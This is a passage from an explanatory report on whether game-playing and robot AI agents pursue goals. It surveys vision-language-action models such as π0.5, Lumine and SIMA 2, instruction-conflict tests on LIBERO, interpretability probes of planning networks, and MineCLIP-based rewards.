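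Testing for goals requires changing the goal and checking whether behaviour changes with it, as it did in VoyagerVision. A further test, not among the six ablations in Voyager's paper, would be to delete the top-level goal from Voyager's curriculum prompt and leave everything else in place. If GPT-4 still proposed better and better tools, the tendency to climb the crafting chain would be in its weights, or in the remaining rules and the list of completed tasks. If it proposed aimless tasks, the tendency would have come from the deleted sentence.

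Even that test could mislead if the goal is in two places at once. Suppose the prompt tells an agent to collect resources and training has also given it a tendency to collect them. Deleting the instruction changes little because the tendency remains, and training out the tendency changes little while the instruction is there. The losses from ablating these parts one at a time would add up to almost nothing because the parts duplicate each other. Voyager's losses add up to more than 100% because its parts depend on each other. To detect a goal in the weights that matches the prompt, researchers have to test the agent with a prompt that conflicts with that goal.

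## One network for planning and control: vision-language-action models

Researchers can run ablations on agents like Voyager and JARVIS-1 by removing the checker or replacing the planner and running the rest. A vision-language-action model, such as SIMA 2, has no separate planner to remove. It is a language model fine-tuned to take images and an instruction and output actions directly, so one network both interprets the instruction and moves the character or robot. Researchers can look for goals in it by changing the instruction and keeping everything else the same. The most careful tests of this kind have used simulated robot arms.

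### How a language model comes to output movements

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Designers therefore have to express movements as tokens, and one way is to number them. For example, if a robot's hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in a single step, designers can divide that range into 256 equal intervals, numbered 0 to 255 from left to right. A move of 2 centimetres to the right then falls in interval 179. The model writes "179", then numbers for the other directions, the turn of the wrist and the gripper. Ordinary software converts the numbers back into motion.

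Early vision-language-action models include Google's RT-2 (2023) and the open-source OpenVLA (2024). According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), developers start with a language model that can read images and fine-tune it on large collections of robot demonstrations. Like VPT, the network learns to predict what the demonstrator did next, but VPT learned from gameplay alone, while these models start with broad knowledge of language and pictures.

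Writing out every number in turn is slow. In π0 (2024) and π0.5 (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence attaches a smaller network, called an action expert, to the language model. It produces several steps of movement at once by a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them little by little:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $A^{0}$ is the random starting point, $A^{1}$ is the finished movement, $\delta$ is the size of each adjustment, and $o$ stands for the camera images and the instruction. The network predicts $v$, the direction and speed of the adjustment. Suppose the movement is a single number, the starting point is 0.8 and the right answer is 0.3. A perfect network predicts −0.5, and ten adjustments of 0.1 × −0.5 bring the starting point to 0.3. The random start doesn't depend on the instruction, so the instruction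 can affect the movement only through $v$.

### What fine-tuning does to language ability

Robot recordings differ greatly from the text and pictures on which the language model first trained. Fine-tuning on them changes the weights and can erase much of the model's earlier ability to reason and understand instructions, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for goal pursuit because GPT-4 used that ability to turn an unfamiliar task into a sensible program.

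Developers have tried several remedies. Some freeze the language model and train only a small action module, which limits how well the model can adapt to physical control. Others mix text tasks into the robot training, which takes a lot of data to preserve knowledge the model already had. *Bring Back Language to Actions* instead merges the weights of the finished action model with those of the original language model, with no further training.

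Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, change the data instead. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, so that the demonstrations look more like what the model has already learned from. A light form of fine-tuning called LoRA is then enough. It leaves each table of original weights $W$ untouched and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are long, thin tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a correction of width 16 adds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Hancock and colleagues report that this avoids catastrophic forgetting.

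Another method, called knowledge insulation, prevents the action expert's errors from changing the language model's weights. In training, an error signal normally travels backward through the whole network and adjusts every weight that contributed to the error. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes blocking this signal where the action expert meets the language model. The action expert can still read the language model's internal state. In a table-clearing test, π0 followed instructions poorly. π0-FAST, a variant that writes its actions as tokens, followed them well but took twice as long. The insulated model also followed instructions well, and it trained as quickly as π0-FAST.

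### Game models that press the keys themselves

Key presses are easier to write as text than the motion of a robot's wrist, because they already have names. *Lumine* (2025) points out that they also have a clear intent that a language model can interpret. Lumine is a ByteDance agent that plays Genshin Impact, a commercial open-world role-playing game. The team built it by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, in three stages.

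| Stage | Recordings of human play | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,731 hours | Basic control of the game |
| 2 | 200 hours with instructions | Following text instructions |
| 3 | 15 hours with written reasoning | Reasoning when the situation calls for it |

Lumine receives five images a second and outputs key presses and mouse movements for 30 time steps a second, six for each image. After the first stage of training, it could handle objects, fight, use menus and navigate, although the recordings had no labels for those skills. After the second, it completed more than 80% of short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes. The finished agent completed a storyline that takes people about five hours, at a similar speed. It also finished a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the roughly five-hour opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, two games it had not trained on.

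Lumine's five hours of coherent play is weaker evidence of goal pursuit inside a single network than it may seem, because the game and stored text also contribute. Commercial games lead the player through missions in a designed order, so the game supplies many of the subgoals. Lumine keeps only up to 20 recent steps in view, about four seconds of play, and relies on its earlier written reasoning for anything older. As with GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3, an aim that is no longer visible on the screen lasts only if the surrounding software preserves those notes.

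*Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes a model trained on more than 500 billion tokens of game recordings and other data. Its developers claim that in their own tests it doubled the previous best success rate in Minecraft. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) uses one model to play with keyboard and mouse, where JARVIS-1 used a planner, STEVE-1 and a crafting shortcut. This change may have shortened the tasks the agent can complete. Lumine's developers put the longest task JARVIS-VLA can complete at about ten seconds of human play, compared with 20 minutes for VPT and Voyager. They were comparing rivals with their own agent, but the gap is large.

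### Why some designers bring back a planner

JARVIS-VLA does no explicit reasoning. Lumine and Game-TARS write out their reasoning at some moments, and each uses one network for both reasoning and key presses. Several robot makers have gone back to two models. Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025) uses a slow model to reason and a fast one to move the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also pairs a reasoning model with an action model, though the action model can also write out its reasoning before it moves the robot.

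One reason to separate planning from control is speed, since a model that reasons for several seconds cannot react in time to catch a falling cup. Another is that a planner without robot training keeps its language ability. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports tests in which Gemini 2.0 controlled a robot without fine-tuning on robot actions, either by writing code or by following a few examples in its prompt.

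Long tasks give another reason to keep a separate planner. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, gave a robot model two instructions that it could carry out separately: put the bowl on the stove, and turn on the stove. When they combined the two, the model failed consistently and repeated fragments of movements from its training. A planner could have sent the commands one after the other, as JARVIS-1's planner does.

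Lumine's developers argue that a separate planner and action model are hard to train together, because each has to adapt to the other while the other is still changing. A planner also doesn't help if the action model ignores its output.

### Changing the instruction

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Models fine-tuned on its demonstrations often succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the test tasks were the training tasks with tiny shifts in the starting positions, so a model could score well by repeating what it had learned in training. They replaced the salad-dressing instruction with "xxx", and the arm still picked up the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air in the bottle's usual place.

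In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how removing the instruction affects performance. They used the official versions of three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, a later form of OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in percent on the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
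| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | None | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | None | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

The Goal column is the exception because its ten tasks all take place in the same scene. A model that picked one of the ten at random would succeed about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly how often OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded. In the other groups, a model can usually infer the task from the scene.

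A blank instruction is a fairly weak test, though, because a person in a kitchen where only one job needed doing might also do it without being told. An instruction that conflicts with the habit is a stronger test. Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but asked for a different task that was possible in them, such as moving an object that had only been part of the background in training. The table shows what the models did, as a percentage of attempts.

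| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

In the OpenVLA-OFT row, the arm completed the wrong task nearly four times out of five, so clumsiness can't explain the result. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, the models touched the requested object more often, with the average rate rising from 39.0% to 64.4%. The familiar object had been drawing the arm away from a request that the models could sometimes follow.

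Rewording an instruction tests much less, because the new wording calls for the same movement and a model that ignored it would pass. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions for ten models, and success fell by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. They took this as a sign that the models pay little attention to language, and when they requested a different object, success fell almost to zero. A newer model in *RoboSeed* (2026) made real progress in robustness, succeeding on 80.0% of all the LIBERO-Plus variations and 83.9% of the reworded instructions.

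### An instruction can select a habit

Some vision-language-action models respond to a new instruction but still reach for the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models and recorded where the gripper first closed. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went back to the old task's location. The three Physical Intelligence models responded to the new request, but they usually went to where the requested object had stood in training, even though it now stood somewhere else.

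Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the same pattern by labelling 381 attempts by π0.5 under altered instructions or scenes. In 69%, the arm repeated behaviour from training, either the scene's original task, another training task or a mixture. In 27%, it followed the new requirement or came close, and in only 4% did its movement become incoherent. They also corrected how the LIBERO-PRO benchmark delivers instructions to a model, so its original figures need some caution.

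When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so it was not blindly replaying a recording. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object in all nine attempts, because that object now stood in the familiar place. Its skilful course corrections might still have impressed an observer who looked only for the second mark of flexible goal pursuit, changing the means when something blocks the way.

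Chen and colleagues explain why training allows this by comparing two idealised policies:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ the scene and $\ell$ the instruction. In the grounded policy, $r$ works out which object the instruction refers to, and $g$ finds that object in the current scene. In the lookup policy, $k$ finds the most similar training instruction, and the arm repeats the action paired with it. If the butter was on the left in every demonstration, both policies reach left in all of them. Both have the same training error, so nothing in training favours the grounded policy.

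To keep the model from tying each instruction to one movement, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements, for example by mirroring the scene from left to right. Success after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59% on average. On a real robot arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Mirroring scenes from front to back at first reduced success on the ordinary Object tasks from 94% to 24%, apparently because the mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals for the model to tell which movement was right.

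*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a model can follow a new request. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes with several objects within reach, where only the instruction indicated which one to pick up. In 100 test scenes with objects it had not seen, the model reached the requested object in 74. When the request was changed to another visible object, it reached that one in 72. The same model can follow instructions well or poorly, depending on whether its training demonstrations made the instruction necessary.

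In the same study, π0.5 reached for an object in all 100 scenes when it had no instruction, and in 99 when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. The prompt determined which object the arm went for, but the tendency to pick something up came from training.

None of these tests includes π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call it "steerable" in their paper's title, which suggests that the company is working on the same problem.

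### Two routes through one network

The arm's movement to the wrong place does not show whether the network has located the right one. Language models of this kind use attention, which lets each token's computation draw on other tokens and weight some more heavily than others. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the name of an object attended to the image patches that showed it. In π0.5 this attention followed the object to its new position, where it reached 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0 and π0-FAST it did not follow the object, even before the fine-tuning on LIBERO.

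All three models were built from the same language model, PaliGemma, whose attention does follow a moved object. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5 to produce text as well as actions, so the result fits the idea that such training preserves language ability. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

Yet π0.5 still mostly reached for the object's old location. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked one connection at a time. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, when image tokens attend to the object's name and action tokens then attend to the image tokens, or directly, when action tokens attend to the instruction. The table gives the number of attempts, out of 200, in which π0.5 reached an object the researchers had moved, excluding cases that a remembered location could explain.

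| Connections | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both intact | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image led to the object, while the direct route led to where the object used to be. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route had almost no effect because both routes led to the same spot. The arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

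Zhang and colleagues then turned the diagnosis into a correction that needs no retraining. At each step of flow matching, they compute the network's prediction $v$ with and without each route. The difference made by the image route is $v_g$, and the difference made by the direct route is $v_d$. They then use

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

which strengthens the first and subtracts the second. On the LIBERO Object tasks with moved objects, the arm reached its target 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The ability to find the object had been in the weights all along, and the habit was overriding it.

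Chen and colleagues intervened on something closer to a stored task. They recorded the internal state that π0.5's action tokens read under one instruction, then substituted it while the arm was working on another. The arm ended up nearer the recorded task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 control runs that kept the original state. So the network does hold a compact record of which task it is doing, and changing that record redirects the arm. But the arm never completed the substituted task. The recorded state also included what the camera saw at the start of that task, so some of the effect may come from those earlier images and not from a change of goal.

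### Plans in game networks without a language model

We can't tell from VPT's play whether its network contained a marker for the next item to get. Researchers have looked for such markers in smaller game networks, which are easier to analyze. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards alone. The network had no language model and was not trained to predict how the game responds to its moves.

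The method is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it runs. For each square of the puzzle, the probe takes the activations $h$ and computes

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; w_c \cdot h$$

where each $c$ is a possible answer, such as "the agent will push a box off this square to the left", and $w_c$ is a list of weights that the researchers fit to examples. They collected the examples from 3,000 games. The probes could recover the squares the agent would later step on and the directions in which it would push boxes, so the plan was present in the network before the agent carried it out. The smallest probes have only 160 weights, which leaves little room for the probe to work out the plan itself. The researchers also compared them with baseline probes to check this.

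A probe can find information that a network never uses. To explain how a Sokoban network builds a plan, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) therefore goes beyond probes and studies the network's weights and how its activations change over time.

An older study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), changed the activations of a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector while the cheese was present, the mouse often behaved as if there were no cheese. In a few mazes it didn't, so the vector captures only part of how the network represents its target.

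The Sokoban network plans several moves ahead, and the maze network has a target that researchers can partly erase, but neither takes instructions. To send the mouse somewhere else, someone would have to alter the maze network's activations or retrain it.

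## SIMA 2: a language model trained to play games

Unlike the Sokoban and maze networks, SIMA 2 follows instructions in ordinary language, and it does so in commercial video games. Google DeepMind built it from a version of its language model, Gemini, and announced it in November 2025. DeepMind could therefore test Gemini on the same game tasks with and without training on play, which helps separate what the training added from what the language model already had.

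### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version of SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), now called SIMA 1, to follow instructions across many games, and said that high scores were not the aim. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes the system. According to DeepMind's later announcement of *SIMA 2*, SIMA 1 learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder". A user had to direct it step by step.

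SIMA 1 included networks that could already interpret images, but it learned language from scratch using the descriptions attached to recordings of people playing. Its vocabulary was limited to the words in those descriptions. It also couldn't write text, so it couldn't reason in words or ask what the user meant.

For SIMA 2, DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. The agent receives recent images of the screen, the instruction, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. Unlike Voyager, it gets no data from inside the game. Like other vision-language-action models, SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, which ordinary software converts into key presses (from a set of 96 keys), mouse clicks and mouse movements. At any step it can also write private reasoning or a message to the user.

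### Learning from recorded play

The recordings come from three research simulations and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. DeepMind mixed them with some of Gemini's ordinary, non-game training data. *SIMA 2* calls this mixture crucial for preserving Gemini's original abilities, but gives no results for a version trained without it.

Some players played freely and described what they had done afterwards. Such a description may not match what the player was trying to do at the time. For instance, someone might chop down a tree to clear a path and later label the clip "gather wood". Other recordings involved two people. A "Setter" watched the screen and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who had the controls, so the instructions prompted the actions. The team then cut the recordings into clips with one instruction each.

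Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so the team added a fairly small set of "bridge" examples. They selected good clips and had Gemini Pro, a larger version of the model, write thoughts and remarks that matched what was on the screen and what the player did. The clips include recoveries from mistakes, sequences of instructions, and questions about the scene.

SIMA 2 therefore learned to explain its actions from another model's after-the-fact explanations of a person's actions. As with JARVIS-1's explanations of failure, the reasoning that SIMA 2 writes may not guide what it does. The paper doesn't test this by deleting or falsifying the reasoning.

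### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After this, DeepMind trained the agent further by reinforcement learning in the same ten environments. Each task consists of a saved game state $s_0$, an instruction $\ell$ and a verification function $v$, which checks the result. In simplified form, the training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\ell,v)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_0,\ell)}\big[v(\tau)\big]$$

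where $\tau$ is one attempt by the agent. If $v(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $J$ is simply the average success rate over all the tasks. Some tasks ask a question about the scene and reward a correct answer. Others have extra rewards meant to make the agent easier to control.

Most of the tasks began as suggestions from hired participants. The team placed them in random game states and asked for several things a player could do from there, so the same scene can appear with different instructions. An agent that always did the same thing in a given scene would fail most of the tasks that start there, so SIMA 2's training should discourage this habit, which led some robot arms to ignore their instructions.

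The SIMA Team did not report the tests that would confirm this, in which the agent gets a blank instruction or one that conflicts with what players usually do in a scene. It is therefore unclear how often SIMA 2 falls back on habit.

### Learning to stand still

SIMA 2 often stops when it has finished a task because DeepMind trained it to. Stopping when finished is the third mark of flexible goal pursuit. The idle moments in SIMA 2's training data come from the bridge examples, which continue after the task is complete.

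The tests reward this behaviour too. Many use software to detect on-screen text, such as the name of a menu the agent had to open. SIMA 1 passed these tests as soon as the text appeared. For SIMA 2, the text often has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu by accident and quickly closes it no longer passes. The SIMA Team argue that this selects for more intentional behaviour.

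When SIMA 2 walks to a campfire and stops there, it is probably following a trained habit that depends on recognition it partly inherited from Gemini. To an observer, this could look like having a goal and recognising that it had been reached. The developers chose training examples to teach SIMA 2 to stop. But to stop at the right moment, it must also recognise a campfire, including in a game whose campfires look different from any in training, and examples of standing still cannot teach that.

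### Scores in familiar games

In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, whether software scored the attempts or five human raters judged each one from video. Its success rate was close to that of people who had experience with the games.

The human players had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds, and they often ran out of time because of inattention, network delays or clumsy menus. They did better when the team removed the limits, particularly in combat, which is also one of SIMA 2's weak areas. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, then chase the deer if it gets away.

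The doubling does not measure how much Gemini contributed. SIMA 2 was also trained on the bridge examples and with reinforcement learning, and one of the games, Space Engineers, was added to the training set only after SIMA 1.

### Games it had not played

The team also tested both agents in held-out environments, which the agents had not seen in training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in 2024. The other was Minecraft, with 50 combat, mining and crafting tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 different starting conditions.

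SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types. A type apparently counts as completed if the agent succeeded under any of the 15 starting conditions, so this doesn't mean that SIMA 2 succeeded 52% of the time.

For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. The team counted only their first attempts, because people learn a game's layout and mechanics within two or three tasks. These players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 of the ASKA tasks.

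The SIMA Team suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored badly. The comparison also favours the agent because it ends at the point where people start to improve. SIMA 2 improves at a new game only if DeepMind trains it further, as the team did in ASKA using the agent's own attempts.

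An example from the game ASKA shows how the two versions differ. SIMA 1 struggled to find a campfire there, though it had seen campfires in other games. SIMA 2 wrote that it would look around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one.

The team tried SIMA 2 in other settings without scoring it. In The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet with a suction device, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the left mouse button. A person gave the instructions throughout, so the order of the subgoals came from that person and the game's plot. SIMA 2 could also walk to landmarks in realistic scenes produced by Genie 3, a world model (a network that generates the next state of an environment in response to an agent's actions).

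### Gemini without the game training

The SIMA Team then gave the automatically scored tasks from the ten training environments to Gemini models that had not trained on gameplay. Flash-Lite, the version they built SIMA 2 from, succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Pro succeeded on 7.0%. The team had put considerable effort into prompts to get the models to write their actions in the right format. They conclude that competent play does not emerge from training on text and images, and that developers have to train for it specifically.

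This is convincing for control. Pro is much more capable than Flash-Lite but gained less than four percentage points, so general ability did little to make up for a lack of practice with keyboard and mouse.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about goals. A model that understood the instruction and kept trying to follow it, but turned the camera too far each time, would score as badly as one that pressed keys at random. In the human baselines, first-time players failed about four out of five Minecraft tasks, but that doesn't mean they weren't trying.

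Real-time play also requires speed, which has little to do with goals. A slow model can lose a fight while it is still deciding what to do, and the SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite for SIMA 2 because larger models respond more slowly. The paper does not specify whether the games waited for Pro's answers.

Gemini models have done much better when they don't have to press keys. Faldor and colleagues beat Minecraft with four agents that also ran on a Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, but played by writing programs. The agents could read the dragon's internal state from the game, including the number of its current behaviour phase. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and for the rest the model was reading results, thinking or writing the next program. Under these conditions the agents kept to one goal until they reached it. Argon is newer and stronger than the models in the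 SIMA 2 experiment, so the two results do not isolate the effect of the interface. But they suggest that a low score with keys and mouse is poor evidence that a model cannot pursue goals.

### What the game training cost

The SIMA Team tested how much general ability Gemini had lost through game training, using three standard benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME (a mathematics competition for American high school students) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The table gives the change relative to the original Gemini model's score, both after training on recordings and examples and after the reinforcement learning that followed.

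| Benchmark | After training on recordings and examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are proportions of the original score, not percentage points. If Gemini had answered 60 of 100 mathematics questions correctly, a 25.5% loss would leave it with about 45 correct answers, and a 15.4% loss with about 51.

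Losing a quarter of a mathematics score, or a fifth of a science score, is not trivial, though the SIMA Team describe the losses as minor and they are small compared with those of robot models that can no longer converse at all. The team also report that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. That is fair on average, since the mean loss was about 15% before it and 14% after, but the mathematics score recovered while the other two fell further. An AIME exam has only 15 questions, so unless the team used many years of exams, a few answers could account for the recovery.

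None of these benchmarks tests planning in a game. The losses matter here mainly because SIMA 2 has to work out for itself what an indirect instruction requires, and weaker general reasoning might make it worse at this. Gemini could barely play before the training and played well afterwards, but its reasoning got somewhat worse.

### What SIMA 2 inherited

A user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". In its private reasoning, it identified the red house down the street as the target, then went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all the instructions in its game training were in English, and it interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. SIMA 1, which had learned only the words in its own recordings, could not have done any of this.

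The meaning of the French words must therefore have come from Gemini, and the ability to turn that meaning into key presses from the game training. Neither could have produced the behaviour alone, much as Voyager's parts depended on one another. But in SIMA 2 both are in the same weights, so nobody can remove one to see what is left.

The French and emoji examples are weaker evidence of goal pursuit than they look because the translated instructions require the same movements as the originals. Rewording instructions for robot arms tests little for the same reason. The tomato example is stronger evidence because the agent had to infer a colour that the instruction did not name and then find it in the scene. In another example, the user described a route to a headset: up to the second floor, left into a room with a tentacle, and on to the end of a hall. SIMA 2 followed the directions in order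 and reported its progress.

All of these are single demonstrations. The SIMA Team do not report how often SIMA 2 succeeds with such instructions, or compare it with a version that has less of Gemini's language ability. SIMA 2 looks much stronger than SIMA 1 on the first mark of flexible goal pursuit, taking on new goals without retraining, but the difference is measured only on the held-out games.

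### Gemini Pro gives the instructions

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro as a separate planner. Every few steps, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video and writes an instruction for SIMA 2 in ordinary language. It also writes a summary, which it receives the next time the software calls it. The summary acts as a memory that can last much longer than SIMA 2's own.

The team show three things that the pair can do:

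- It built a campfire from a diagram. Pro worked out from the picture that it needed wood and stone, and SIMA 2 gathered them, opened the building menu and placed the fire.
- It obeyed the instruction "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". When the user then wrote "Jump", the character stayed on the ground. When the user thanked it for the game, it replied that it had not enjoyed playing.
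- It played a guessing game in which the user thought of an object nearby, and the agent walked around and asked questions until it could name the object.

The SIMA Team explain that SIMA 2 on its own generally follows the current instruction rather than an earlier one. It therefore has trouble with standing orders such as "do the opposite". When Pro directs SIMA 2, Pro can keep the order in its summary and convert each user request into an instruction that SIMA 2 can carry out without being given the rule.

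This is close to the design of JARVIS-1, with Pro as the planner and SIMA 2 in the role of STEVE-1, but SIMA 2 can do more with each instruction. During a short task, the goal stays in the network's recent history, and the network's weights turn it into action. During a longer task, the goal has to be kept in text that Pro writes and the surrounding software passes along. Whoever writes Pro's prompt can change this longer-term goal without modifying SIMA 2.

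The advantage for DeepMind is that it can replace Pro with a better model without retraining SIMA 2. The paper gives no success rates for the pair and includes no test of SIMA 2 alone on the same three tasks. The demonstrations therefore show that a separate planner can supply lasting goals, but not how reliably it does so or how much it adds.

### Limits and what has happened since

According to the SIMA Team, SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been met. Its memory is short because a longer one would make it respond too slowly. Precise mouse and keyboard control and reliable understanding of complicated 3D scenes are also unsolved problems.

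Outsiders have had little chance to measure SIMA 2's performance, because DeepMind released it only as a research preview for a small group of academics and game developers. Nearly all the published figures are therefore DeepMind's own. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him as describing real-time play from visual input alone as "hard mode". He was open to SIMA 2 being useful for robots, but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

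DeepMind does not appear to have announced a successor to SIMA 2 by early October 2026. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, still present SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent. When DeepMind released Genie 4, a newer world model, it suggested that generated worlds could be used to train agents like SIMA, according to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

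The company's new games research focuses on what SIMA 2 does worst. Moufarek and Bolton describe a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one continuous world since 2003. They want agents that can remember far more than fits in a model's context, learn new skills without losing old ones, and plan over weeks or even years. The work starts in an offline copy of the game, and they have not yet reported how any agent performs there.

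## Language models as judges of success and sources of reward

SIMA 2's reinforcement learning used tasks that software could check, for example by detecting a menu's title on the screen. Most things a player can do in an open-ended game have no such check. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compiled about 3,100 Minecraft tasks. About half of them, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, had no simple rule for judging success.

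A trained model can supply the missing judgement. Voyager calls GPT-4 to judge success while the agent plays. Other systems use the judge only in training, where its output serves as the reward for a second network. That reward has to be a number, and researchers have found several ways to get one from the judge.

### Matching a video to a sentence

CLIP, the network that JARVIS-1 uses to compare scenes, can embed text as well as pictures, and a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 640,000 short clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft, each paired with the narrator's words at that moment. The result, MineCLIP, compares the last 16 frames of the agent's view with the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and with other descriptions, such as "milk a cow". It outputs the probability $P_G$ that the goal is the description that fits. The reward at each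 step is

$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N_T},\; 0\right)$$

where $N_T$ is the number of descriptions, so $1/N_T$ is the probability that a random guess would give. With four descriptions, a probability of 0.7 earns a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.2 earns nothing.

The table gives success rates in percent for agents trained with different rewards. The hand-written rewards use exact data from inside the game, such as the distance to the animal.

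| Task | Hand-written reward | MineCLIP, formula above | MineCLIP, raw $P_G$ | MineCLIP, change in $P_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 62.8 | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 48.3 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 52.3 | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 41.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Subtracting the baseline accounted for most of the difference. Across these four tasks and four combat tasks, Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards. But a test on eight tasks, with three training runs each, could easily miss a real difference, and MineCLIP's results on the sheep tasks look much worse. In these tasks the agent also received a separate reward when the game's data confirmed success, so MineCLIP only had to guide it toward that success.

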